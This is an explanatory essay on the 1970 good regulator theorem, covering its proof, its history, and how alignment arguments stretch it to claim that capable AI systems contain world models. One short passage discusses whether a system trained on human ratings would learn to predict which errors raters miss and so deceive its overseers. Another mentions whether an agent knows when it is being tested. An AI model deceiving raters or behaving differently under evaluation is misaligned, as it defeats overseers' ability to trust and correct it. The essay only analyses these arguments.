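# The good regulator theorem and what it supports in arguments about AI alignment

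## Regulators, models and the claim of 1970

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948 and described as the study of "control and communication in the animal and the machine". Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, both of the University of Illinois, published the theorem in 1970 in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", which is also the paper's conclusion. A regulator here is anything that chooses actions to control an outcome, such as a thermostat, an airport control tower or a brain.

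Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, cite the theorem as a reason to expect that any sufficiently capable AI system contains a model of the world. Conant and Ashby proved a much weaker result, and since 2021 several researchers have tried to prove something closer to the claim in the paper's title.

### The hunter and the pheasant

Conant and Ashby's own example of regulation is a hunter firing at a pheasant that flies past. They describe it with five sets of events, a scheme they took from Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* of 1950:

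- D, the disturbances. The bird comes at one angle or another, the wind and the light vary, and the hunter happens to be standing in some posture or other.
- S, the system. This is everything in the dynamics of bird and gun that lies outside the hunter's brain.
- R, the regulator, which here means the variables inside the hunter's brain.
- Z, all the outcomes that may occur, hits and misses alike.
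- G, the good outcomes, a subset of Z. Here G contains the cases in which the shot hits the bird.

A disturbance puts the system into some state, and information about it also reaches the regulator, which responds. The system's state and the regulator's response together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby write this last step as a function, ψ, which works like a lookup table that gives the result for each combination of flight path and aim. The hunter cannot change the table or the bird, only how the aim depends on what the hunter perceives about the bird. The hunter is a good regulator if the aim and flight path together produce a hit for every disturbance. The same notation fits an airport, where D is snow and mechanical emergencies, S is aircraft positions and remaining fuel, and R is the control tower.

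News of a disturbance can reach the regulator early or late, and Conant and Ashby illustrate the difference with a cow. A centre in the cow's brain raises heat production when the blood cools. This is error-controlled regulation: the temperature has to fall before anything happens, so some variation in the outcome always remains. But the cow also senses cold at the skin. If someone drives ice-cold air past the animal, its blood temperature goes up without falling first, because the nervous system has responded to the cause of the coming error. Cause-controlled regulation of this sort can in principle be perfect. Conant and Ashby thought error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior" and wrote the rest of their paper with cause control in mind, though they held that the theorem applies to both. (An ordinary room thermostat, which turns on the heating once the room has cooled, is error-controlled.)

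### Measuring success

In their 1970 paper, Conant and Ashby considered three criteria for successful regulation: the outcome always falls inside G, the root-mean-square deviation of numerical outcomes is small, or the entropy of the outcomes is small. They chose entropy because it still works when outcomes can only be sorted into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

Entropy measures, in bits, how spread out a probability distribution is. The formula is

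H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes z. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. A hunter who hits nine birds in ten, with outcomes sorted only into hits and misses, produces an entropy of about 0.47 bits. "Successful regulation" in the theorem means that H(Z) is as low as the available actions can make it.

This definition no longer includes G. A hunter who always misses also produces an entropy of zero. Low entropy makes an outcome predictable, but anyone who applies the theorem has to assume separately that the outcome is desirable.

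### Policies, beliefs and regret

A regulator's policy is the rule that determines its actions from what it observes and from its goal, if it has been given one. "Heating on below 19 degrees, off otherwise" is a deterministic policy, since the same reading always produces the same action. A thermostat that turned the heating on nine times out of ten at 18 degrees would have a random policy. Conant and Ashby write a policy as p(R|S), the probability of each response given each state of the system. In a deterministic policy, all of these probabilities are 0 or 1.

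A regulator can sometimes act randomly without performing any worse. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes a system state in which two responses lead to the same outcome. A regulator that tossed a coin between them would do exactly as well as one that always picked the first. Conant and Ashby count the coin toss as needless complexity, and this preference for simplicity matters a great deal to what they prove.

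The hunter in the theorem knows the system's state exactly. Real hunters and machines usually have to infer it, and the result is a posterior, the probabilities assigned to the system's possible states after an observation. Suppose half of all pheasants fly out of the left hedge and half out of the right, and a rustle on the left precedes 80% of the left-hand flights but only 20% of the right-hand ones. The hunter should assign the left hedge a probability of 50% before any sound and 80% after a rustle on the left.

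The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learning system learns to act by trial and reward. The regulator is here called an agent, and it typically acts many times in succession, so we need to describe how each action changes the situation. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a maintenance robot that has to repair a faulty machine or else find an engineer and report the fault. The environment's transition probabilities are the chances of each possible next state, given the current state and the action taken. If the machine is faulty and the robot tightens a bolt, the machine might run again with probability 0.7 and stay broken with probability 0.3. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of these probabilities with a bounded error. This is a fairly demanding sense of "model",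 because a robot that knew only that the machine was broken would still lack the probabilities of what each action would do.

Regret measures how far an agent's success rate falls short of the best achievable, as a fraction of that best. If the best possible robot would get the machine repaired or reported in 90% of cases, and the actual robot manages 72%, its regret is 0.2. An agent facing a nearly hopeless task can fail most of the time and still have low regret, because even the best possible agent would rarely succeed.

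### What Conant and Ashby hoped to show

In 1970 engineers were already building models of air traffic around New York and of the hormone balance of pregnant sheep. Conant and Ashby observed that engineers did this hoping a model might help, while a sponsor could still think the work a waste of time. With a proof that regulation requires a model, the designer of an airport's control system could start by building one, "relieved of the nagging fear" that someone would later judge the work useless. In their discussion, Conant and Ashby describe the theorem's first effect as changing model-making from optional to compulsory.

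Conant and Ashby's larger hope was that the theorem would be the basis for a "theoretical neurology". Many people had suggested that the brain works by building models of its surroundings, but as far as they knew, only as a possibility. If the brain is a regulator whose job is its owner's survival, and every good regulator must be a model, then the brain must model its surroundings (the paper's last words are "it must"), and physiologists can look for the models. They compared this with the study of the heart. Hydraulic engineers know what a pump ought to do, so they can measure how efficiently a heart does it, and a theory of regulation would provide a similar standard for brains.

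In the abstract's more technical wording of the central claim, a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it controls. Two things are isomorphic when their parts match one to one and the relations among the parts match too. A subway map is roughly isomorphic to the subway, because each station on the map stands for one real station, and stations connected by a line on the map are connected underground, although the distances are wrong. On this reading, the claim is that the regulator and the system have the same structure.

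Conant and Ashby knew that "model" was hard to define. Their section on models includes a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains, and an electrical network whose currents imitate the flow of groundwater in Arizona, and they could find no natural boundary at which such things stop being models. Isomorphism was no easier to pin down, since mathematicians had extended it in so many directions. Conant and Ashby even conceded that adjusting the definitions might make practically any assertion true, including their own title. In the theorem itself, they settled on a relation much looser than matching structure, in which the regulator's response is a function of the system's state.

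### How the result travelled

According to the LessWrong explainer, the paper has over 1,700 citations and is "notoriously unfriendly to readers". The explainer's author found no account of the proof in any control theory textbook, and the best existing guide was a 44-page primer from a website that no longer exists. Because the paper is hard to read and its title is quotable, a fair number of its citations are probably for the title alone.

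Cyberneticians treat the result as a law. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* presents it as a stronger version of Ashby's earlier law of requisite variety, which holds, roughly, that a regulator needs responses as varied as the disturbances it faces. For example, a hunter who can aim in only three directions cannot cover all six of a flock's well-separated flight paths. The 1970 paper's title adds that the regulator must also resemble what it regulates.

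In 1976, Francis and Wonham published a related result in control theory, the branch of engineering that designs regulators. Their internal model principle states that, under certain conditions, a controller that perfectly cancels a given class of disturbances must contain a working copy of whatever generates them. To cancel a steady hum, for example, it needs its own oscillator at the same pitch. The principle is precise, but in its classical form it covers only linear systems. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) treats it as Conant and Ashby's idea under another name. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) more cautiously describes it as a rigorous statement that fills a similar niche.

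The larger hope continued in neuroscience with the free energy principle, a theory associated with Karl Friston. It holds that living things persist by keeping down the surprise in what they sense. *The Markov blankets of life*, a 2018 paper based on this principle, concludes that an organism will over time become a model of its environment, and calls this "entirely consistent" with the good regulator theorem. The conclusion rests on the free energy principle's own premises, so the theorem makes it more respectable but does little to prove it.

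The claim in the 1970 paper's title also appears in arguments about consciousness. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) reports that some defenders of machine consciousness reason from effective regulation to an internal model, and from the model to some form of experience. It rejects the second step because a thermostat regulates room temperature and nobody thinks it is conscious. But it accepts the first step "entirely", and with it the claim in the title. Specialists in neural networks have been more cautious. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) says the 1970 paper inspired many people, as well as its own definition of a model, but sets the theorem aside because the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

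The physicist James Crutchfield wrote a commentary on Conant and Ashby's paper, *Requisite Complexity*, for the collection *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science*. He reinterprets the paper using nonlinear dynamics, information theory and computational mechanics (the study of how much structure and memory a process contains), and presents current complex systems research as a revival and extension of Wiener's cybernetics. Some of that later mathematics makes the 1970 ambition look harder to fulfil, because chaotic and self-organising systems resist prediction. Crutchfield considers the inherent difficulty of prediction and design a main lesson of twentieth-century mathematics and physics. A designer who accepts that a regulator must have a model may therefore still be unable to get a good one.

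*A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to apply the theorem to present-day AI. It proposes that a learning system's world model should be a compressed representation whose states correspond one to one with those of the system it has to handle. A regulator can have too few states or too many. In one of the paper's illustrations, a regulator with three states misses some properties of a system with six. In another, a regulator has twenty states for a system with three, and the extra states only add ambiguity.

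They then look for conditions that would strain such a regulator. In a simulation, the system's signals pile up and reach the regulator in irregular bursts, like avalanches on a sandpile, and each burst knocks it away from equilibrium. A regulator exposed mostly to quiet periods will model them well but fail when an avalanche comes. Even if it learns how large avalanches tend to be, it can still lose track of when they happen. In a second illustration, they add increasing amounts of noise to a photograph of Ashby, as is done when training image generators. In a third, an agent turns through 90 degrees between learning phases, so that what it learned in one orientation interferes with the next and becomes useful again after another turn.

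This work offers ideas about how regulation breaks down under unfamiliar conditions, but it gives little help to someone who wants to know whether an existing AI system contains a model. Alicea and colleagues rely on Conant and Ashby for the claim that a regulator needs a model, rather than proving it themselves. The one-to-one correspondence they build on is also stronger than the function from states to responses that the 1970 theorem establishes. They simulate how the kind of regulator they describe might behave, but do not inspect a trained network to see whether it is one. They use the theorem, in their words, as "an abstract analogy to intelligence", and leave open whether good regulation defines information processing in an embodied system.

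The underlying dispute predates current AI systems. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from a loop of sensing and acting with no internal representation. Richens and colleagues note that many successful agents have since been built without an explicit world model, and that evidence is growing that some of them learn an implicit one anyway. They ask whether there is a "model-free shortcut to human-level AI". In alignment, the system is already built and working but its internals are hard to read, so the question becomes what one may conclude about it from its good performance.

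## Identifying the claim an alignment argument needs

Someone who watches an AI system perform well and concludes that "it must have a model" may mean any of five things:

- The mapping claim is that the regulator's action is a function of the system's state, so that the same state always gets the same response.
- The description claim is that an observer can consistently describe the regulator as having beliefs about its environment.
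- The information claim is that someone who knows the agent's policy can work out facts about the environment from it.
- The storage claim is that the agent's internal state must carry certain information about the environment.
- The use claim is that the agent consults an internal model to predict the results of possible actions, and chooses between them on that basis.

Conant and Ashby proved the mapping claim for regulators that are as successful and as simple as possible. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (2022), a forum post, calls this result "correct but trivial". But alignment arguments usually need the storage claim or the use claim.

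### A thermostat and a chess program

A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off otherwise satisfies the mapping claim, because its action is a function of the room's temperature. It would still satisfy that claim if an electrician crossed the wires and the heating came on only above 19 degrees, but the description claim would then be harder to defend. An observer who assumed that the device wanted a room at 19 degrees would have to say it believed that heating cools rooms, and its own readings would keep contradicting that belief. The observer could make the description fit the readings by deciding that the device wanted extreme temperatures. That flexibility is a weakness of the description claim, since the beliefs an observer attributes to the device depend on which goal the observer picks.

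An observer can easily describe a correctly wired thermostat as believing that the room is too cold. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task in this way, although the agent's model under that interpretation may be trivial.

But the thermostat's policy contains very little information about its environment. A comment on *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021), a LessWrong post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's discussion of thermostats to point out that the same device could control the water level in a tub or the speed of a car. Nobody could tell from the switching rule alone which of these it was regulating. Someone who also knew that it kept a room warm could deduce that the heater warms the room, but not how quickly or how much heat escapes through the windows.

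Now take a program that plays chess endgames from a table listing the best move in every position. Here the information claim does hold. By letting the table play both sides, anyone could work out which positions are won and a good deal about how the pieces move. Yet as long as the program sees the whole board on every turn, nothing in it has to keep track of the game. It could wipe its working memory after each move and play just as well. (The table itself sits in the program, of course, so anyone who makes a storage claim has to say whether they mean information about chess in general or about the game in progress.)

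Suppose the program instead receives only the opponent's latest move, as a blindfold player does. The right reply to "rook to e4" depends on where the other pieces are, so the program now has to keep a record of the position between turns. The storage claim holds for that record. The use claim still fails, because the program looks up the position in its table and plays the listed move without working out what would happen next. A conventional chess engine does work this out. It tries moves on an internal board, considers the replies and picks the move with the best prospects. With enough computing time, it could choose exactly the same moves as the table, so an opponent could not tell the two apart.

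The five claims also don't form a single scale. Many thermostats turn the heating on below 18 degrees, turn it off above 20, and leave it as it was in between. At 19 degrees the heating may be on or off, so the action isn't a function of the current temperature, and the mapping claim fails. But the switch stores a little information about the past, because its position shows whether the room was last too cold or too warm.

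### What training is supposed to produce

Most alignment texts that go beyond the mapping claim trace back to Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a LessWrong post from February 2021. It proves a storage claim, namely that under certain conditions the memory of an optimal regulator must hold the posterior over the system's states. A reader drew a much broader conclusion from it in the comments, that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended real-world tasks will "build, remember, and use internal models of their environments" for something resembling expected utility maximisation.

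The reader also sketched how this would happen in practice. A network contains many subnetworks, some of which already make fairly good decisions, and training gives these increasing weight. They will include a component that compresses early information and keeps it until later information shows how to use it. If the training tasks are varied enough, this component will come to store a lot of information about the world. The reader conceded that real training data might not be varied enough to meet the theorem's condition exactly. Wentworth replied that the sketch was basically correct, but that anyone applying the theorem to a particular network would first have to decide which parts of the setup are the system, the regulator, the memory, the inputs and the outcome.

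If we accept the sketch, it establishes the "build" and "remember" claims. It also shows that the network uses the information in the everyday sense, since storing information that never affected a decision would waste memory. But the blindfold chess program also uses its record of the board in that sense, and it predicts nothing. The "use" claim needs a further argument that the network works out the consequences of its actions, which the theorem doesn't provide.

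A second reader, who was preparing a summary of the post, stopped earlier in the argument. This reader treated the training data as the early information, the network's weights as the memory, and the images that the trained network later has to classify as the new information. The weights will therefore encode information about the world and can be thought of as a model of it. This claim is about what the weights store about the world in general, and it doesn't assume that the network plans. The first reader wanted someone to write the result up as a paper, because many people would want to cite it in arguments about agency, about how AI systems model humans, and about mesa-optimisers (trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective). Those arguments need different claims, so a single citation could not support all of them.

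*Convergence Towards World-Models* (2022) extends its argument as far as planning without using the theorem. The body of the post never cites the theorem, and only a comment links to Wentworth's repair of it. The post treats the environment as a network of variables, each depending on its neighbours a moment earlier. The system observes some variables, sets others and receives a score that depends on a third group.

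Suppose the score depends on a room's temperature and the system controls only a boiler valve. The valve affects the radiator one step later and the room a step after that, and in the meantime open windows and visitors also affect the temperature. The best valve setting therefore depends on all these things, and the more steps there are between the system's action and its target, the more of the environment matters. According to the post, though, some influences may cancel out, in which case a simpler summary is enough. This argument is about the ideal action, so it supports a mapping claim.

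The post then considers how a system that starts out knowing nothing could find such actions. The system tries simple rules of the form "if I observe this, do that", and some process has to determine which rules deserve credit for a good score. The post argues that this process conveys information about the structure of the environment, so the system is already learning a world model, "even if only implicitly". The argument is the same whether the credit is assigned inside the system or, as in machine learning, outside it.

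But it does affect what the system stores. An electrician who uncrosses the thermostat's wires uses the knowledge that heating warms rooms, but the repaired thermostat contains no more knowledge of heating than before. An external training process can improve a system's behaviour in the same way. The post's better argument for storage is that a system whose target is far away can do more if it combines its observations into an estimate of what it cannot see. That is plausible for complicated tasks, but the post presents it as an informal model. The post's "world model" is also only a set of statistical correlations in the input, which is much less than the transition probabilities that Richens and colleagues have in mind.

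Once a system has a model, the part that selects actions could ignore the model and always give the same output, look up an answer in a table, extract one by a more sophisticated calculation, or search for actions that would bring about a desired state. Only the last, which the post calls the planning loop, satisfies the use claim. A chess grandmaster combines lookup and search, playing a memorised reply to a familiar tactic in one position and searching for a win in another. One reason the post gives for expecting advanced systems to plan is that a single good search procedure, shared by all of a system's rules, would take less memory than many separate ones. This reason applies to systems that perform many kinds of task, but a narrow system could do without planning.

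Wentworth's *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* compares two ways of finding the heaviest rock in a pile that does not exceed a reference weight. We can use a balance scale to check the rocks one at a time, discarding any heavier than the reference and keeping the heaviest of the rest so far. Or we can weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet, search the spreadsheet for the best rock and then retrieve it from the pile. Both methods find the same rock, but only the second uses a map, which is the spreadsheet. Wentworth groups thermostats and heat-seeking missiles with the first method and Google Maps with the second.

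Maps take effort to make, but they are worth making when information arrives before the task is known, or when many tasks can share one map. Wentworth uses the repaired theorem here to argue that a system "should" use an efficient internal map when it learns only later which game it is playing. The quotation marks are his, and they are appropriate because the theorem covers only what the system has to keep. The claim that the system will search what it keeps rests on the effort saved by reusing a map. The post notes that an optimal controller might minimise expected cost under some model without explicitly representing that model, and that many feedback controllers work well even if our model of the system is slightly wrong.

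### Modelling society, overseers and oneself

Writers also move from "a model of the system" to a model of the people who judge it. In *What's the Use of Consciousness?*, Frith and Metzinger (2016) make a version of this argument about humans. They propose that regret arises when a person's preferences conflict with those of their group. People who feel regret punish themselves on the group's behalf, and because they dislike the feeling, they anticipate it and choose differently. On their account, the group's preferences have become part of the person's model of themselves.

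This argument needs the use claim, or something close to it: people must represent what their group wants and take the prospect of regret into account when they choose. Frith and Metzinger support that with psychological research, including experiments in which anticipated regret affected people's choices. They mention the good regulator theorem, adapted to social systems, in a single sentence that they could delete without weakening the argument much. The theorem would not give them the claim they need anyway. In the sentence before it, they describe societies as regulating themselves through control mechanisms that include many individuals. Even if we took the 1970 title literally, the model would then be the whole arrangement, and no single member would have to contain a model. A commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post similarly found the mathematics not very relevant to the argument and the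 argument still plausible.

The same reasoning applies to AI systems that people train by rating their answers. *Convergence Towards World-Models* holds that a system that does not know what it is supposed to do will learn everything it can about the world, including where its feedback comes from, to find out. If human raters provide the feedback, the system would learn about the raters.

How much the system has to learn depends on the raters. If all of them prefer short answers, training can produce a system that always answers briefly and stores nothing about raters. If half of them prefer long answers, and the wording of a request shows which kind of rater wrote it, a successful system has to respond to the wording. A lookup table could implement this mapping from evidence about the rater to a style of answer. An argument that the system will deceive its overseers usually assumes much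 more, for example that it predicts which errors a rater would miss. This is a use claim about one part of the environment, the overseers. A result about models of "the environment" does not establish it unless the system must predict its overseers to do well.

Mick Ashby's *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* (2020) relies much more heavily on the 1970 theorem. It lists nine properties that a regulator needs to be both effective and ethical, and applies the list to regulators ranging from courts to superintelligent machines. Ashby treats the 1970 paper as having proved the claim in its title, and within two sentences he refers to a regulator's "internal model". One of the nine properties is predictability, which requires models of the system "and of the regulator itself" that are accurate enough to rank the regulator's possible actions by their outcomes. He calls this requirement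 "nothing other than the good regulator theorem".

An alignment argument needs much more than the theorem proves. It needs the use claim, that the regulator ranks actions by their predicted outcomes, whereas Conant and Ashby proved the mapping claim. The theorem also gives no basis for claiming that the regulator models itself, because Conant and Ashby define the system as what lies outside the regulator. The hunter's aim has to depend on the pheasant's flight, but the theorem doesn't require the hunter to have a model of their own brain.

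Mick Ashby also gives a second argument for each property. He asks whether a regulator could be effective without it, and finds the answers "rather obvious". The ordinary thermostat is an awkward case for predictability, because it predicts nothing and still keeps a room comfortable. In his formula, a regulator's effectiveness is the product of six properties, each between 0 and 1, so a regulator that cannot predict would have an effectiveness of zero. He does not intend anyone to calculate real numbers with it. If we credit the thermostat's designer with the predicting, then the model is in the designer's head, and an argument about what superintelligent machines contain cannot use it. On his website, *Ethical Systems & Ethical Cybernetics*, he makes the theorem the second step in rebuilding cybernetics from first principles, after the requirement that a regulator have a purpose.

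### Whether interpretability has something to find

Interpretability researchers study the internal workings of neural networks, and some hope to find a network's beliefs about the world there. An argument that they will succeed needs the storage claim. The information claim is too weak, since a patient analyst can work out from the chess table that a position is won even though no entry in the table records wins. The description claim is weaker still, because the beliefs may come from the observer rather than the network.

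One commenter under Wentworth's 2021 post suggested using his theorem as a search method. If a regulator has to carry information from an early input to a later decision, researchers could look through its internal state for whatever persists in between, and expect to find the posterior there. This is a good use of a storage claim because researchers would know both where to look and what to look for. However, the method works only for systems that meet the theorem's conditions, and the posterior may not be stored separately from everything else. A programmer could take any program with one module that models the world and another that plans, and write a second program that behaves identically but mixes the two jobs together. Good performance alone therefore cannot guarantee a separate, identifiable world model. Wentworth ended his post on rocks and spreadsheets by asking how we could recognise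 a map embedded in the world, or a search running on it, and left the question open.

### Uses from 2025 and 2026

Some recent texts still repeat the claim in the 1970 title without qualification. *Every Good Regulator Must Be a Model*, an undated web page, says that anyone who regulates well and carries no unused machinery has built a model: "Not might. Have." The page relies entirely on the theorem, but its mention of machinery suggests a claim about the regulator's insides. In Conant and Ashby's proof, simplicity is a property of the policy and rules out pointless randomness, so an enormous chess table with one move per position would count as simple. *From Maps to Metabolism*, from 2026, also accepts the title's claim.

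Researchers who prove their own theorems tend to mention the 1970 result as background. Ruffini credits it with grounding the idea that controllers embed models "explicitly or implicitly", but adds that it is "only proven in limited settings" and takes a different approach. The phrase "explicitly or implicitly" is broad. A chess engine with an internal board has an explicit model, and someone might say that a table of moves has an implicit one. Virgo and colleagues settle on the description claim partly because, they note, researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model.

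Richens and colleagues begin with the use claim, writing in their introduction that humans rely on world models to set abstract goals beyond what they currently sense and to plan actions deliberately. They then prove an information claim, that the policy of a sufficiently general agent contains enough information to recover an approximate world model. This is enough for one of the safety applications they have in mind, in which an overseer checks an agent's plans against an extracted model. The overseer needs that model to be accurate, whether or not the agent ever uses one. A reader who cites the theorem to show that the agent plans, or that it knows when it is being tested, would also need evidence about what happens inside the agent.

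## Working through the original proof

The proof of the mapping claim takes about a page of the 1970 paper and relies on one fact about entropy. Conant and Ashby's theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator of a system produces events related to the system's events by a mapping from S to R. A mapping assigns exactly one action to each state, although several states may share an action. A regulator is optimal if no other policy would give the outcomes a lower entropy, H(Z). Conant and Ashby give "simplest" a meaning only in the last step of the proof.

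### What the proof assumes

The proof starts from given sets of states, actions and outcomes, and makes four assumptions about them:

- Each state of the system has a fixed probability, which the regulator cannot change.
- The policy p(R|S), which gives the probability of each action in each state, describes the regulator completely.
- The state and the action together determine the outcome through the table ψ, with nothing left to chance.
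- All optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes.

Conant and Ashby make the last assumption only for convenience. They remark that without it the proof would be more complicated but not essentially different. They do not need the variables to be numbers, or effects to be proportional to causes. The regulator may even have a memory, as long as the sets of events are suitably defined.

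The second assumption is strong, because a policy can prescribe a different action for every state only if the regulator can tell every state from every other. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Alfred Harwood's sequel to his LessWrong explainer, gives the example of a system whose state is a string of ten bits and a regulator that sees only the first five. The regulator cannot distinguish any string from 31 others, so it has to treat all 32 alike. The 1970 theorem doesn't cover such a regulator. A reader of the explainer treated the European Union as the regulator and worldwide AI development as the system. The assumption fails in that example because officials cannot observe the state of AI development anywhere near perfectly.

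### Why an optimal regulator leaves no doubt about the outcome

Suppose pheasants fly left or right with equal probability, and the hunter sees which way each bird goes and can aim in one of two directions. We record whether the shot hits the bird, passes to its left or passes to its right, so there are three outcomes.

| | Bird flies left | Bird flies right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim left | Hit | Miss on the left |
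| Aim right | Miss on the right | Hit |

A hunter who ignores the bird and tosses a coin to decide where to aim hits half the time and misses to each side a quarter of the time. The entropy of the outcomes is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits.

The main part of the proof is a lemma that all the actions an optimal regulator might take in a given state lead to the same outcome. Harwood's explainer expresses this as H(Z|S) = 0, which means that the state determines the outcome.

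The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes takes action r₁ and sometimes r₂ in the same state, and that these lead to different outcomes, z₁ and z₂. Let p₁ and p₂ be the total probabilities of the two outcomes, counting all the states in which they occur, and let z₁ be at least as likely as z₂. Now change the policy in this one state, so that the regulator takes r₁ slightly more often and r₂ slightly less often. The probability of z₁ rises by some amount Δ, that of z₂ falls by Δ, and all the other outcomes keep their probabilities. Only two terms of the entropy formula change, and they become

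−(p₁ + Δ) log₂(p₁ + Δ) − (p₂ − Δ) log₂(p₂ − Δ).

The rate at which this expression changes as Δ grows is log₂[(p₂ − Δ)/(p₁ + Δ)]. The top of the fraction is smaller than the bottom, so the logarithm is negative and the entropy falls. But we assumed that the regulator was optimal, so no policy can have a lower entropy. The supposition was therefore false. (If the two outcomes start out equally likely, a shift in either direction lowers the entropy.)

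The proof relies on the fact that making two probabilities more unequal, while keeping their sum the same, always reduces entropy. The explainer also derives this without calculus. We can think of the outcome as being determined in two stages. The first determines whether it is one of the pair z₁ and z₂ or something else, and if it is one of the pair, the second determines which. Making the two probabilities more unequal leaves the first stage unchanged and makes the second more predictable, like replacing a fair coin with a biased one.

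The coin-tossing hunter illustrates the lemma. When the bird flies left, the hunter sometimes hits and sometimes misses on the right. Across all birds, 50% of shots are hits and 25% are misses on the right, so aiming left more often at birds that fly left lowers the entropy. If the hunter aims left at them three times in four, the entropy falls from 1.5 to 1.30 bits. If the hunter always does so, it falls to 0.81 bits. The same reasoning applies to birds that fly right, for which the hunter is still tossing a coin. If the hunter always aims right at those birds, every shot is a hit and the entropy is zero.

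John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* makes the same argument with a larger change. The regulator switches entirely to the action whose outcome is more likely overall, rather than shifting a little probability to it. This also lowers the entropy, because the more likely outcome becomes even more likely.

The lemma requires the regulator to see the state exactly, so that it can change its behaviour in one state without changing it in others. It also requires the probability of the state to stay the same when the policy changes, since otherwise p₁ and p₂ could move in other ways. The lemma does not restrict what the regulator does in a state with zero probability, because nothing it does there affects the entropy.

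### From one outcome to one action

The lemma is about outcomes and the theorem is about actions, which matters when several actions have the same result in a given state. Suppose the hunter can hit a bird flying left by aiming at either its head or its body. A hunter who tosses a coin to choose between these aims hits every time and is therefore optimal, but the hunter's action isn't a function of the bird's flight.

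Conant and Ashby deal with this by picking one of the equivalent actions arbitrarily and giving it a probability of 1 and the others 0. The outcomes and their entropy stay the same, so the new policy is also optimal. Once they do this for every state, the policy consists only of ones and zeros, which makes it a mapping. They call it the simplest optimal policy "in an obvious sense", and the proof is finished.

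A regulator that violates the lemma has a higher outcome entropy, so a successful regulator must produce a single outcome for each state. It can still choose randomly among actions that lead to that outcome, just as the hunter can toss a coin between head and body without raising the entropy. The last step of the proof uses the preference for simplicity to reduce these actions to one for each state.

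Conant and Ashby acknowledge in their first comment on the theorem that some regulators may be just as successful as the simplest ones without being models of their systems, but they call all such regulators "unnecessarily complex". *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* takes this phrase to mean unnecessary randomness, which is all that the last step of the proof removes. The qualification contradicts the word "every" in the original paper's title. As Virgo and colleagues point out, the theorem establishes only that some good regulators are models.

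Harwood's explainer works through both steps with a slightly larger case, with three equally likely system states and three regulator actions. In the first state, the regulator tosses a coin between two actions with different outcomes. One outcome then has a probability of 5/6 and another 1/6, so the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always takes the action that leads to the more common outcome, the entropy drops to zero, consistent with the lemma. A variant of this regulator instead tosses a coin in the second state, between two actions that both lead to the common outcome. The entropy is already zero, and we can simplify the regulator by dropping either action in that state. This example therefore has two simplest optimal regulators, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

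One commenter under the explainer wondered whether this was really the whole theorem and asked if anyone else who understood it could confirm that. Another pointed out that Wentworth had stated the same result, and Harwood quoted the original wording. Ruffini also describes the core of the theorem as the existence of a deterministic mapping from states to actions. He adds that the mapping preserves structure relevant to the task, but no step of the proof requires that.

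### Searching among mappings

Conant and Ashby also draw a practical lesson, that anyone looking for the best regulator need only search among the mappings. The hunter with two aims has infinitely many policies, since the probability of each aim can take any value, but only four of them are mappings:

| Policy | Outcomes | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim where the bird flies | Always a hit | 0 bits |
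| Always aim left | Half hits, half misses on the left | 1 bit |
| Always aim right | Half hits, half misses on the right | 1 bit |
| Aim away from the bird | Half misses on the left, half on the right | 1 bit |

The converse of the lemma is false, because all four of these policies give each state a single outcome but only one is optimal.

A hunter who started with the policy in the last row and kept only small changes that reduced entropy would stay with the worst possible aim. If this hunter starts to aim correctly at one bird in ten, hits become a third possible outcome and the entropy rises from 1 bit to 1.37. In a comment under the sequel, Harwood says that the theorem concerns optimal behaviour and not how a regulator learns it.

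### When several outcome distributions are equally good

The assumption that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes fails when we record only hits and misses, because a hunter who always misses is then as optimal as one who always hits.

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* notes that the theorem doesn't need this assumption. The original proof compares a single optimal policy with a slightly altered version of itself, so it doesn't matter whether some other policy reaches the same entropy in a different way.

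The sequel proves the lemma differently, using the concavity of entropy, which means that a mixture of two different distributions always has higher entropy than the average of their entropies. When all three outcomes are recorded, the results of the hunter who tosses a coin for every bird are an even mixture of the results of two other hunters, who toss a coin only for birds flying right. One always aims left at birds flying left and has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The other always aims right at them and has an entropy of 1.5 bits. Their average is about 1.16 bits, which is lower than the coin-tosser's 1.5 bits. At least one of the two must therefore have lower entropy than the mixture, so a regulator that randomises between actions with different results can't be optimal.

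This proof doesn't require knowing which outcome is more likely. It also works if the outcome depends partly on chance, such as when a gust of wind sometimes blows the shot off course. In that case, an optimal regulator can randomise between the two actions only if they lead to the same distribution of outcomes, rather than the same outcome. Harwood uses the argument to extend the theorem to such cases and to regulators that see only part of the system.

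### How the best mapping depends on the other states

The proof works for any fixed probabilities of the states. Conant and Ashby note that if the probabilities change slowly, the theorem still applies to any period in which they are roughly constant, but the best mapping may change from one period to the next. They describe the regulator as a "time-varying model" of a time-varying system.

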